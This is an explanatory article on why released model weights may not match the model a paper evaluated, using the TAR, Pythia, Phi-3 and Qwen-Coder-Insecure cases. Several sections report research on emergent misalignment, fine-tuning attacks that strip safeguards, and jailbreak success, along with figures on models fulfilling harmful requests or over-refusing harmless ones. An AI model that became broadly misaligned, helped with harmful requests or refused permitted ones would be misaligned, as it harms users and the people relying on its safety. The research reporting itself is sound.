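# When a released model is not the model a paper evaluated

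## What makes a released model the same model that a paper evaluated?

AI safety and alignment researchers spend much of their time testing trained models. They count how often a model deceives, flatters or helps with something dangerous, and publish the counts. They often also release a model online so that others can check the work or build on it. Readers usually assume that this released model is the evaluated model, the one tested to get the published counts.

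Whether a released model counts as the same model a paper evaluated depends on what the reader wants to conclude from the paper. Authors sometimes find a mistake after publication and retrain the model. Some upload a different training run from the one they tested, and some companies test an early version and release a later one. Even an exact copy can behave differently when run with other settings.

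### Weights, runs and hubs

Nearly everything a language model has learned is stored in its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them. The model's architecture is the fixed set of calculations that applies these weights to incoming text to predict what comes next. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights using examples. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on extra data, to suit it to a task or change its manner. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights the public can download. Outsiders can compare the files directly only when a model is open-weight.

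A checkpoint is the set of weights saved at one point in a training run, and a single run can produce many. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, describe a family of research models from the group EleutherAI for which they saved the untrained starting weights, ten checkpoints from the first 512 steps, and another after every 1,000 steps. Two checkpoints from the same run can differ in the very behavior a safety researcher is studying. One such behavior is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that in open models it typically sets in late, after 75 to 100% of the learning of the narrow task. An author who evaluated a misaligned model from such a run but uploaded a slightly earlier checkpoint could therefore release a model that behaves well.

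Chance also affects training. The computer draws random starting values for any new weights and shuffles the training examples, and a number called the seed fixes those draws. A different seed leads to different final weights. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) defines a recipe as every input to training apart from chance: the model that training starts from, the data, the procedure and its settings, the software, and the rule for what may vary at random. A run is one execution of the recipe, and the checkpoint it produces is one sample from that recipe. Publishing the seed may not be enough to reproduce the model, because the same seed can give a different model on other hardware or with other library versions.

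People share the results through model hubs. The largest, Hugging Face, hosts more than 3 million models in repositories, which its *Hub documentation* describes as version-controlled folders. Most of those models derive from a much smaller number of base models. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) traced 52,227 language models on the site to 299 base models, mostly through fine-tuning and quantization (storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory, which rounds the numbers). When an owner changes the files, the hub records a commit, which Hugging Face's *Getting Started with Repositories* likens to a "revision" of the project. The repository keeps the same name, so someone who knows only the name can find the repository but can't tell which version a paper evaluated.

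### What a published number belongs to

Running a model's weights requires choosing several other components and settings. A tokenizer splits text into tokens, the word fragments that the model processes as numbers. A chat template adds fixed text and markers that separate the user's messages from the model's earlier answers. A system prompt, if there is one, puts standing instructions before the conversation. Numerical precision is the number of bits the computer uses for each value. Sampling settings control how the program picks each token from the model's probabilities. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, and higher temperatures give other tokens more of a chance. The system may also include other software, such as a search tool, a content filter, or scaffolding that lets the model work through long tasks.

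These affect how a model behaves, as the chat template shows. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, two open chat models, expect different markers around a user's message, and Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* says both would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* calls the usual effect "severe, silent performance degradation". No error message appears, so the person running the test sees only a model that seems rather stupid or rather unsafe.

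An invented paper will make the whole set-up concrete. A team fine-tunes an open-weight chat model with 7 billion weights on bad medical advice and names the result Heron-Med. The team reports that Heron-Med gives misaligned answers 20% of the time when the questions have nothing to do with medicine. In full, that 20% belongs to the following:

- Weights: the last checkpoint of the run with seed 0, at commit 7c41e0b of the team's repository.
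- Tokenizer: the base model's, from the same commit.
- Chat template: the base model's, with no changes.
- System prompt: none.
- Numerical precision: 16 bits per weight, no quantization.
- Sampling settings: temperature 1.0, at most 2,048 tokens per answer, 100 answers to each question.
- Surrounding software: one stated version of one library, on one type of graphics processor, with no tools and no filter.
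- Questions: eight, printed in the appendix.
- Scoring: a dated version of GPT-4o, at temperature 0, marks every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. The team discards answers below 30 for coherence and counts the rest as misaligned if they fall below 30 for alignment.

The sampling and scoring lines follow a real appendix, from *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026). The last two lines describe how the model was measured more than the model itself, but the number still depends on them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the usual measurements of emergent misalignment because the rates shift with the small set of questions, the choice of judge and the cut-offs. If somebody downloads Heron-Med, swaps in a newer judge and gets 12%, the difference may come from the judge rather than the weights.

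For models that a company serves over the internet, *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers test commercial models, adds the test date, the access tier, and the reasoning mode and effort to the list. The date matters because the same name can refer to different versions at different times. The replication study *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) found that the plain name "gpt-4o" referred to the August 6, 2024 version at the time of its tests, and warns that the name may later refer to a different one.

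Papers do not always supply everything on such a list, although reporting standards exist. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), written for tests of chemical and biological risk, asks developers to state their prompting, sampling, tools, scaffolding and any fine-tuning done for the test. But when the American standards agency NIST introduced its own draft guide in 2026, it wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". Even *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026), a careful study of these same technical factors, admits that its saved files do not record the software versions for every run.

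### Five degrees of sameness

Suppose now that a reader has a model on disk and a paper in hand. The two can match to five different degrees.

A released model matches the evaluated one most closely when their files are identical. A reader who downloads commit 7c41e0b of Heron-Med gets exactly the files the team loaded, and can prove it by comparing checksums.

A released model may also store the same values in a different file format. For one model that Hailey Schoelkopf uploaded, the Hugging Face *Commit History* shows that the original weights were uploaded as a PyTorch file and that a later commit added a version in the "safetensors" format. Conversion should not change the values, but mistakes are possible and easy to check for. When Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) moved a set of models from one software library to another in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*,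 they had to rename and split blocks of weights. They then confirmed, at each model size, that the converted model gave the same raw output scores as the original code.

The same weights under other settings are a looser match, as when Heron-Med runs at temperature 0 or with a system prompt telling it to be careful. Quantized copies fit best at the outer edge of this category, because rounding changes the weights. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) tested 4-bit copies of five open models under the default settings of the program Ollama, and asked three of them to answer within 75 words. The paper reports these details and notes that quantization may explain part of the models' failure to understand altered prompts. Someone who downloads the full-precision Llama 3.1 8B has the model the paper names, but in a different set-up from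 the one it tested. Much smaller changes can also matter. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that scores shifted with the number of processors and the number of prompts handled at once.

Rerunning the same training recipe produces new weights. EleutherAI publishes such reruns with the seed number in the name, from pythia-410m-seed1 to pythia-410m-seed9. A rerun can also be unplanned. *ConvMemory v2* (Pan, 2026) describes a small model that reorders search results from a chat history, and reports a ranking score of 0.6560, averaged over five seeds. The original experiment did not save its checkpoints, so the model on the hub is a later export from the same recipe with one of the five seeds. Pan says that 0.6560 is an estimate for the method, not a measured score of that checkpoint.

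The last case is a different model released under the same or a similar name. In March 2023, EleutherAI replaced the public Pythia models with ones retrained with somewhat different training settings, and moved the old set to another address. In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test for AI, scored a version of OpenAI's o3 now known as o3-preview at 76% with low computing effort. The o3 that OpenAI released the following April scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the two are different models. It also notes that the preview had more computing power available per question, so the drop in score cannot be attributed entirely to the weights.

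These degrees rank how much two models share, not how alike they behave. Identical files with a broken chat template may perform far worse than a sound rerun. Every retrained Pythia model has new weights, yet according to EleutherAI's *pythia 70m* model card, the old and new suites show no difference in benchmark performance. A benchmark average can stay the same while particular answers change, so the next question is what the paper claimed.

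### Claims about a method and claims about a model

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguished findings about a model artifact from findings about the procedure that produced it, meaning the architecture, the data and the training method. Thousands of papers had reported on BERT, an early language model from Google, and experiments on such models often used a single checkpoint. The results of such an experiment hold for the checkpoint tested, but a single checkpoint can't show whether they also hold for the procedure, so Sellam and colleagues trained 25 new BERT checkpoints.

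The Heron-Med paper could make claims of both sorts. "Fine-tuning on bad medical advice can cause broad misalignment" is a claim about a method. It still applies when the model is retrained, and a rerun is better evidence for it than a second look at the original files. If the team lost its weights and uploaded a model from a new run, that would matter little to a reader interested in the method. One run is enough to support the word "can", but "usually does" requires more, and published evidence from several runs tends to be thin. Among 198 model cards (the descriptions that accompany models on a hub) from a random sample of fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, Choi and colleagues found three that reported results from more than one training run.

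The claim "Heron-Med recommends violence when a user says they are bored" is about one model, so testing it requires the same weights. The same is true of a claim that a particular jailbreak (a prompt built to get past a model's refusals) works on the model, or that a particular pattern of internal activity carries the bad trait. Rerunning the training might reproduce the general tendency but none of the details. Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern in safety training: how often jailbreaks succeed depends strongly on the training data, while which jailbreaks succeed depends far more on the individual pretraining run.

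Reproducing the 20% result itself has the strictest requirements. The file format can change, but the weight values and everything else on the list must stay the same. A claim that Heron-Med is safe or unsafe to use requires testing the same weights under the conditions in which people will run them, because users bring their own system prompts and settings. Results about the old weights don't automatically apply to a different model with the same name. A finding about the method might still apply if the recipe changed only a little, but someone has to rerun the test to know.

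Problems arise when a paper slips from one kind of claim to the other. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) guards against this by listing every checkpoint with its recipe and seed. Seven of the checkpoints share the main recipe, but only six come from independent runs, because the seventh continues one of the others. The paper warns that mixing up the entries "produces numbers that describe no model that was actually trained".

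### Disclosed and undisclosed mismatches

Pan, EleutherAI and OpenAI all told the public that the released model was not the earlier one. Other mismatches become known only because an outsider happens to find them. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) used Pythia to study how models memorize their training data, which requires knowing what data each checkpoint had been trained on and when. It dropped the 2.8-billion-weight model after finding "a potential mismatch" between the public checkpoints and the order of the data. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) reported a defect in the step-116,000 checkpoint of the 1-billion-weight model and masked the affected part of the analysis.

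Nothing in either case suggests that anyone meant to mislead. A project that publishes many checkpoints for each of many models has many chances to upload a bad file, and its authors may not know they have. If a paper doesn't say whether the released model is the one it evaluated, that is weak evidence of anything, since authors who did release the evaluated model often don't say so. Openly saying that the models differ isn't a sign of bad faith either. EleutherAI retrained Pythia to make it a better-controlled research tool, and reran the paper's experiments on the new models.

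Disclosing where a released model came from keeps readers from wrongly assuming it is the model the paper evaluated, but it doesn't tell them how the released model performs. Pan fully discloses the origin of the public checkpoint, but people who download it still have no separately measured score for it.

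## What happens when authors correct and retrain a model after publication?

Authors who find a fault in a model they have released can publish a warning and leave the files unchanged, or they can train a corrected model, called a revised variant, and offer it in place of the old one. Two models are then associated with the same paper, but the paper's results are for only one of them. If the authors later revise the paper too, its results may be for the revised variant instead of the original.

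A method called TAR is an unusually good example because its authors put both the faulty and the corrected model online, and a second group of researchers tested both.

### The first TAR model

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, and a few weight updates are often enough to undo its developer's safety training. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) proposed TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), a safeguard meant to survive such fine-tuning. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, and trained versions that no longer showed expert knowledge of biosecurity, chemical security or cybersecurity.

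They measured that knowledge with WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions that test expertise closely related to the dangerous material, but not the material itself. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The unprotected Llama model scores 70.5% on the biosecurity questions. A good safeguard should lower the score to about 25% and keep it there when somebody attacks the weights.

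TAR's training uses two collections of text. The forget set holds the kind of material that the model should lose, and the retain set holds what it should keep. Training begins by scrambling the model's internal activity on the forget set, while ordinary training on the retain set continues. After that it rehearses attacks. The program fine-tunes the model for up to 64 steps, as an attacker would, measures how far the attack got, and then adjusts the weights it started from so that the same attack would get less far. In simplified form, this stage looks for the weights θ that minimize

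4 × (average success of the simulated attacks on θ) + 1 × (damage to θ on the retain set)

The damage term is small when the model still predicts the retain set well and its internal activity on that text has barely changed. The term protects all text in the retain set, including any that doesn't belong there.

The paper's first version, from August 2024, tested the biosecurity model against 28 simulated attackers. Most fine-tuned it for 1,000 steps, and two for 5,000. The paper reported that two of the 28 attacks defeated the safeguard, but the abstract still said that adversaries could not remove it even after "thousands of steps of fine-tuning". The team released its code and models on August 7.

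### Contaminated data and a second checkpoint

Part of the retain set was Magpie-Align, a public collection of instructions and answers used to train models to behave like assistants. After the release, Tamirisa and colleagues discovered that it contained a significant amount of forget-set material, so they had been training the model to keep some of the same biology knowledge they were trying to remove.

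The first public checkpoint, later known as TAR-Bio-v1, scored 24.0% on the standard test of biosecurity questions, about what guessing would get. The same weights scored above 45% when other researchers wrapped the questions in Llama's chat template and read the full answers, so the model still had knowledge that the standard test had missed. Tamirisa and colleagues describe this as an "input-space vulnerability", a weakness that a user can exploit through the prompt without changing the weights.

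On October 14, 2024, the team posted a notice on its code page, *tamper-resistance* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024). The team wrote that it had found and resolved the contamination and trained a new model, TAR-Bio-v2, and asked readers to "use this model for evaluations." According to the revised paper, the team cleaned the data but kept the method and training settings the same, and the vulnerability disappeared.

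The new weights are in a separate repository, Lapis Labs' *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-TAR-Bio-v2*, and did not overwrite the old ones, so a script that loaded the first model in September 2024 would still have loaded it in November. But this arrangement depends on readers finding the notice. A few months after the upload, the v2 repository's own README was 284 bytes long, enough for two or three sentences.

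### A seed that did not work

The August results had another fault that cleaning the retain set could not fix. The TAR team had set seeds to control the order of the examples in its simulated attacks, but a Hugging Face component that divides the data among several processors was replacing those seeds with a default one. As a result, the test attacks, which were supposed to be unfamiliar, presented their examples only in orders that had already come up during training.

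Outside researchers discovered the problem. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) shuffled the data themselves before passing it to the TAR team's code, and found that the outcome of an attack varied a great deal from one shuffle to the next. They also identified the overridden seed as a likely cause. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed the fault and corrected it. They then ran one 1,000-step attack five times with different seeds. The safeguard held in all five runs for about 500 steps, after which the results diverged.

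Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues tested everything again, using 500-step attacks with three seeds each, and rewrote the paper around the results. The new version, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), appeared at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

| | August 2024 edition | 2025 conference edition |
|---|---|---|
| How long the safeguard lasts, according to the abstract | Thousands of steps | Hundreds of steps |
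| Simulated attackers, biosecurity | 28 | 26 |
| Length of each attack | 1,000 or 5,000 steps | 500 steps |
| Chemical security score before and after attack | 29.2%, 27.6% | 28.4%, 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity score before and after attack | 26.3%, 29.5% | 23.6%, 28.6% |

Other wording became more modest. The August abstract called tamper-resistance "a tractable problem", while the conference abstract says only that progress on it is possible. The conference edition also states that the work deals with fine-tuning attacks and not jailbreaks, a sensible addition given the weakness discovered in how the first model handled prompts.

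The new edition drops the claim about very long attacks but still reports a large advantage. After attack, the biosecurity model scores 35.2% on average, compared with 61.3% to 66.0% for the four rival safeguards in the same table.

The abstract went from "thousands" to "hundreds" because of the correction to the seeds, not the retraining, although both corrections appeared in the same revision. Cleaning the data produced a new model. Correcting the seeds made the measurement more accurate, and would have been necessary even if the retain set had been clean. The retrained model, v2, does not meet the claim in the August abstract, though someone who knows only that TAR "had a data problem and was retrained" might assume it does.

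The team must also have retrained the TAR models for chemical security and cybersecurity, which the notice on the code page did not mention. TAR's scores before attack changed between editions in both of these areas, as well as in biosecurity. Those scores can't depend on how long the attacks lasted or how the examples were shuffled, and for the rival methods they stayed the same. RMU, for example, has 27.5% on chemical security in both editions. The paper also refers to new "models" in the plural. Qi and colleagues report that only the biosecurity checkpoint was public when they did their tests, so outsiders could not compare the old and new versions of the other two.

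The biosecurity scores before attack suggest that each public checkpoint is the model evaluated in one of the editions. With the standard question format, Qi and colleagues measured v1 at 24.0%, the figure in the August edition, and v2 at 28.1%, the figure in the 2025 edition. A mismatch arises when someone reads one edition and downloads the other's model. The authors' own request led people into this mismatch, because the revised preprint is dated February 10, 2025, and for almost four months before then they were asking outsiders to evaluate v2 while the August preprint gave results for v1.

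### What changed between v1 and v2

Qi and colleagues, most of them at Princeton and some at Google, had finished testing v1 when the TAR team released v2. They made v2 their default at the team's request, but kept their v1 results and published the two side by side where the difference mattered, which provided the only independent record of what the correction did.

| Test | Unprotected Llama | TAR-Bio-v1 | TAR-Bio-v2 |
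|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge), % correct | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| BBH (hard reasoning tasks), % correct | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval (programming), % correct | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Sorry-Bench, % of harmful requests fulfilled | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| Perplexity of answers to harmless biology questions | 3.8 | 5.0 | 16.4 |

Perplexity measures how improbable a piece of text is according to a language model, so garbled writing gets a high value. Qi and colleagues used GPT-2, a small older model, to measure the perplexity of the answers to 100 basic questions such as "What is microbiology?"

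Retraining changed the model considerably, but someone who ran only MMLU could reasonably conclude otherwise, because the two checkpoints score less than a point apart on it. V1 fulfilled well over half of the harmful requests in Sorry-Bench, far more than the Llama model it was built from, while v2 fulfilled about a third. V2 also recovered part of the reasoning and programming ability that v1 had lost.

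But v2 is much worse at ordinary biology. When asked what microbiology is, it produced a string of unrelated word fragments in several languages and scripts. Removing the contamination from the retain set may well have caused this. Qi and colleagues describe the contamination as "many biology-related data points." Those texts had kept dangerous knowledge in the model and had probably helped keep harmless biology in it too.

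Some of these differences depend on the prompt format. For the ability tests and Sorry-Bench, Qi and colleagues tried each model with and without a special marker at the start of the prompt and reported the better result. V2 improves on v1 in reasoning and programming only without the marker. With it, v2 scores 0.2% on BBH and 0.0% on HumanEval. The biology result holds in all four prompt formats that Qi and colleagues tried, with v2's perplexity ranging from 16.4 to 91.6 and v1's never going above 7.1.

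They also ran every test in the table five times, and the differences between v1 and v2 are much larger than the variation between repeats, except on MMLU, where the two versions barely differ. But the repeats all measure the same two checkpoints. The team published only one model trained on contaminated data and one on clean data, and two training runs on identical data would also have differed somewhat. The contaminated retain set is a good explanation for the prompt weakness, because the mechanism is clear and the weakness disappeared when the contamination was removed. It is less certain to explain, say, the entire fall in the Sorry-Bench score.

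Three results hold for both checkpoints, and these are the safest to treat as findings about TAR. Both checkpoints lost about ten points on MMLU. Both almost lost the ability to solve school mathematics problems, scoring 1.5% and 4.8%, compared with 74.4% for the original model. Both also fulfilled more harmful requests than the original did.

One comparison in Qi and colleagues' study seems to be flawed because it sets results for v2 beside results for v1, which they don't point out. They repeated three of the original attacks on v2, five times each, and plotted the results with red lines for the accuracy that the TAR paper had reported after the same attacks. Those lines almost certainly show results for v1. An appendix matches the three attacks to numbers 23, 3 and 19 in the TAR paper's list, and the only edition on the preprint server at that time was a 2024 one, with attacks of 1,000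 steps or more.

Their main conclusion doesn't depend on comparing v2 with v1. For each of the three attacks, the best of their five runs on v2 brought the biosecurity score back above 60%, not far below the unprotected model's. They also observe that the figures reported in the August paper fall within the range of their own runs, but a range measured on v2 can't confirm figures measured on v1.

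### Pythia: new models under the old names

When EleutherAI corrected and retrained its Pythia suite, it gave the new models the original names and moved the earlier ones to repositories marked "v0". It announced the retrained suite in April 2023, so loading pythia-160m gave one set of weights in February 2023 and a different set in May.

In January 2023, a few months before the April retraining, EleutherAI changed how it counted the models' parameters and renamed Pythia 125M to Pythia 160M without changing its weights. The retraining then changed the weights but kept the new names. A paper that refers to "Pythia 125M" must therefore have used the early weights, while "Pythia 160M" could refer to either version.

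EleutherAI's model cards list what it changed:

- Every model now processes about 2 million tokens of text between adjustments of its weights. The early 160M, 410M and 1.4B models had processed 4 million.
- The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, now falls to a tenth of its peak by the end of training for every model. In the early suite it had fallen to zero for the two largest.
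- The retrained models use Flash Attention, a faster way of doing one of the main calculations.
- EleutherAI saved extra checkpoints from the very beginning of training.

The inconsistencies mattered much more for the suite as a whole than for any single model, and they don't mean that the early models were broken. Pythia exists so that researchers can compare models that differ in size but otherwise had the same training. If the two largest models follow a different schedule from the rest, a researcher who sees something odd at 6.9 billion weights can't tell whether size or schedule caused it.

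The old and new suites may differ in ways that their matching benchmark results don't show. Most benchmarks count right and wrong answers, and two models can give mostly the same answers while assigning slightly different probabilities to ordinary text. As a precaution, researchers should not mix the versions in any study that measures probabilities directly, as studies of memorization and training dynamics usually do.

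### New weights in the same repository

Pythia's early models have their own repositories. An owner can instead upload new weights to the existing repository, which leaves the previous version only in the commit history.

In June 2024, Microsoft replaced the weights of Phi-3-mini, a small open-weight chat model it had released in April, with a version it had trained further in response to customer feedback. Microsoft was improving a product rather than correcting a faulty experiment, but the effect on other people's research is the same. A paper from that summer that identifies the model only as "Phi-3-mini" could refer to either version. The model card gave a commit hash for the earlier weights, but this only helps readers who already know which version a paper used.

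| Model | What the original name loads now | Where the earlier weights are |
|---|---|---|
| TAR-Bio | The August 2024 model | Under the original name |
| Pythia | The retrained model | In separate repositories marked v0 |
| Phi-3-mini | The updated model | In an older commit of the same repository |

### Should the faulty model stay in place?

Developers have good reason to steer people away from a model with a known fault. Most researchers who download TAR want to learn about the method, and the prompt weakness in v1 came from a mistake in preparing one dataset. If v1 had remained the only public model, many evaluators might have found the same weakness and reported it as a limit of tamper-resistant training. Researchers also fine-tune released models and build new ones from them, so an uncorrected fault can spread. On these grounds, both the TAR team's request and Qi and colleagues' decision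 to comply with it were reasonable.

But a retrained model can have new faults. V2 fixed the weakness its authors knew about but turned out to be nearly useless for harmless biology. The October notice did not mention this, and the authors may not have known. If v2 had taken over v1's name, a user who noticed the garbled answers would have had nothing to compare them with and might have concluded that TAR had always behaved this way.

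Anyone who wants to check the original numbers or work out what went wrong also needs the old weights. Qi and colleagues could show that the prompt weakness was specific to v1 because they had both checkpoints and could ask them the same questions. Testing v2 alone would never have revealed the weakness, and without v2 for comparison they would have blamed the method.

The stronger case is for keeping both the original and the retrained model and giving the retrained one a new name, though evidently not every publisher of weights does this.

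If the corrected model is released under a new name and the original stays available, old scripts still load the original, and a paper can name the model it tested without ambiguity. However, new users may find the old name first and never see the correction. A warning at the top of the old model card that describes the fault and links to the replacement would prevent most of this confusion.

Pythia's arrangement suits newcomers better, because they get the improved models by default, but the results of older code can change without any error message. This was probably reasonable for a suite that was only a few months old and whose main paper was just appearing, but it would be a poor choice for a model that dozens of papers had already tested.

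Some faults, such as reproducing private training data, are serious enough to justify taking a model's old weights down. TAR-Bio-v1's fault is not, because the biology knowledge that training failed to remove was already available in the unprotected Llama model, which anyone can download and which scores 71.1% on the same questions in Qi and colleagues' tests. Authors who do have to withdraw a model can still publish the checksums of its files and keep a private copy, so that the original results can be checked if someone later disputes them.

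## How far apart are two training runs of the same recipe?

TAR's two public checkpoints came from different data, but a rerun on the same data also gives a different model. Outsiders sometimes have to rely on a rerun, for instance when a company keeps the original model private. How well the rerun stands in for the original depends on how much runs vary. Average scores on ordinary benchmarks usually vary little, but the rates of bad behavior that safety papers report can vary a lot.

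### Why a rerun gives different weights

In fine-tuning, most weights start at the base model's values, so a new seed mainly changes the order of the examples. Order matters because each update changes the weights that the next one starts from.

Two training runs with the same seed can still differ, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which its numbers are added. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, the only whole numbers available just above 256 are even. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258. A graphics processor splits long sums among many small units, and a different chip or software version may split them differently. Training programs usually keep running totals at higher precision, which shrinks the errors but does not eliminate them. Each training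 step starts from the result of the previous one, so a tiny difference early in training can grow.

Outsiders also have to reconstruct the recipe itself, which is difficult even when much of it is public. *SelfCodeAlign* (Wei et al., 2024) presents a method for teaching a code-writing model to follow instructions, and describes the resulting model, StarCoder2-Instruct, as "fully transparent". The data, training code and weights are all public. Yet when a user ran the published training command, the resulting model scored 7 points below the public weights on HumanEval, a gap of 11 or 12 out of 164 programming problems. The user had tested both models in the same environment.

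Another user retrained the model without changing any settings and got a training curve identical to one the project had posted, but the retrained model's HumanEval score didn't match the paper's. The user asked whether the paper's score came from the last checkpoint or an earlier one. The matching curve showed that training had gone the same way, but not which checkpoint the paper evaluated.

Two people can run the same command and still train with different recipes, because the batch size depends on the number of processors. Each processor works through 64 examples before the weights change, so one processor gives batches of 64 and eight give batches of 512. This difference may have nothing to do with the 7-point gap.

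### Similar averages, different answers

The most thorough measurements of variation between seeds come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). They trained five small Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million weights, nine more times each, using the same code, data and settings but new seeds. With the originals, this made fifty runs.

Accuracy was generally consistent across the ten runs at each size. Only two of the fifty runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model, fell more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both had sudden spikes in their training loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts its training text. Someone who downloads pythia-410m-seed3 as a typical example of the recipe gets an unusually poor one, and the name doesn't indicate this.

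Individual answers were much less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. By the end of training it was about 0.5. On a test with four equally popular options, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs choose different options on 37.5% of the questions, even if their scores are almost the same. These models are tiny by current standards, and some of the disagreement probably comes from questions on which both are guessing, so larger models may well agree more often.

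Fine-tuning also adds variation. In the BERT experiments that Chang and colleagues review, changing the fine-tuning seed caused more disagreement between models than changing the pretraining seed. This matters because most models that safety researchers train and release are fine-tuned.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found the same sort of variation in how harmful a model becomes. It compares sets of five models that differ only in the fine-tuning seed. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with 1 billion weights, trained on Dolly, an ordinary instruction dataset, could score either 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness. Some of that gap comes from randomness in sampling the answers. However, fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case.

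How much the seed matters also depends on what a researcher measures. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three safety-training recipes on Qwen3-8B. During training, the two runs of a recipe never differed by more than 2.3 percentage points in how often they gave unsafe answers to harmful requests, but they differed by up to 8 points in how often they refused harmless ones. A rerun of one of these recipes could therefore reproduce the safety result well and still refuse noticeably more harmless requests.

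### Two models called Qwen-Coder-Insecure

Jan Betley and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment in 2025, after fine-tuning models on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI does not publish. Among the open-weight models, it was strongest in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Later researchers reported that about 6% of the fine-tuned Qwen model's answers were misaligned and another third were incoherent.

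One such model, Emergent Misalignment's *Qwen-Coder-Insecure*, is public. Its repository is under an account named after the paper, and the file history shows that all the weights came from a single fine-tuning job, ftjob-d2de71249d3d. According to the model card, the model was "trained for the paper". But nothing in the repository connects this job to a particular result, so the files alone don't show whether the paper's figures for Qwen-Coder include this run. To compare the public model with the paper, readers would need the authors to match the job to their results.

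A second repository, EleutherAI's *Qwen-Coder-Insecure*, has the same model name as the original but holds a rerun that started from another account's copy of the same base model. According to its card, the rerun, unlike the original, gives no misaligned answers to the paper's questions, "for reasons we don't currently understand." A paper that mentions only "Qwen-Coder-Insecure" could refer to either a standard example of emergent misalignment or a failed attempt to produce it.

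The strength of this finding depends on how many answers it is based on, which the card doesn't report. If a model gives misaligned answers 6% of the time, someone who asks it eight questions once each has about a 61% chance of seeing none. After 100 answers, the chance is 0.2%. If EleutherAI sampled many answers to the questions, the two models almost certainly behave differently. The cause could be an unlucky run, a difference in the training code, or something about the copied base model. The repository stores its weights in 32 bits instead of the original's 16, but the extra bits alone wouldn't remove the misalignment.

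In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (FAR.AI, 2025), Cundy used Betley's code and base model. Both teams fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. An adapter's rank determines how many new weights it has. Cundy did 54 runs, with three seeds at each of 18 ranks from 2 to 512.

Misalignment appeared at a rate of only around 2%. The average rate rose with adapter rank to a peak near rank 50, then fell. Cundy had predicted a peak at intermediate ranks, on the theory that a small adapter can more easily change a model's whole personality than teach it a specific skill. The support for that theory is weak, as Cundy acknowledges. Most of the effect came from two questions, one about the model's wish and one about making a quick buck. The runs above rank 192 also used a base model quantized to 4 bits, so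 rank was not the only thing that changed.

Only the three seeds at any one rank are reruns of the same recipe. Changing the rank changes the recipe, so most of the 54 runs can't show how much results vary when Betley's own recipe is repeated. The runs do show that other people can produce misalignment in this model with the original code, and that the effect is small enough to miss.

*Replication of Betley et al. (2025)*, a blog post by xplorer1, describes another failed attempt, this time with the base model kept in 4-bit precision throughout. The fine-tuned model answered 57% of unrelated questions with code, and the judge often marked that code as misaligned because it was insecure. A control model trained on secure code answered 54% with code. When the blogger removed the code answers, the gap in misalignment between the two models mostly disappeared.

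This is one person's experiment, and its explanations are doubtful. Xplorer1 suggests the effect may require changing all the weights, but Betley's team used LoRA too. The suggestion that 4-bit training suppresses the effect also fits poorly with Cundy's results, which include significant misalignment at high ranks. The post is more useful as a warning about measurement, because a raw misalignment rate of 18% would have looked like a strong replication to anyone who hadn't read the answers.

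### When only one seed shows the effect

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 other open models, with two seeds each. For each seed, it compared the alignment scores, on a scale from 0 to 10, of a model trained on insecure code and one trained on secure code. Two of the 12 models showed a statistically significant gap with both seeds, and three showed one with only one seed.

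| Model | Gap with seed 100 | Gap with seed 200 | Significant with |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 | Both seeds |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | Both seeds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06 | Seed 200 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29 | Seed 200 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00 | Seed 200 |

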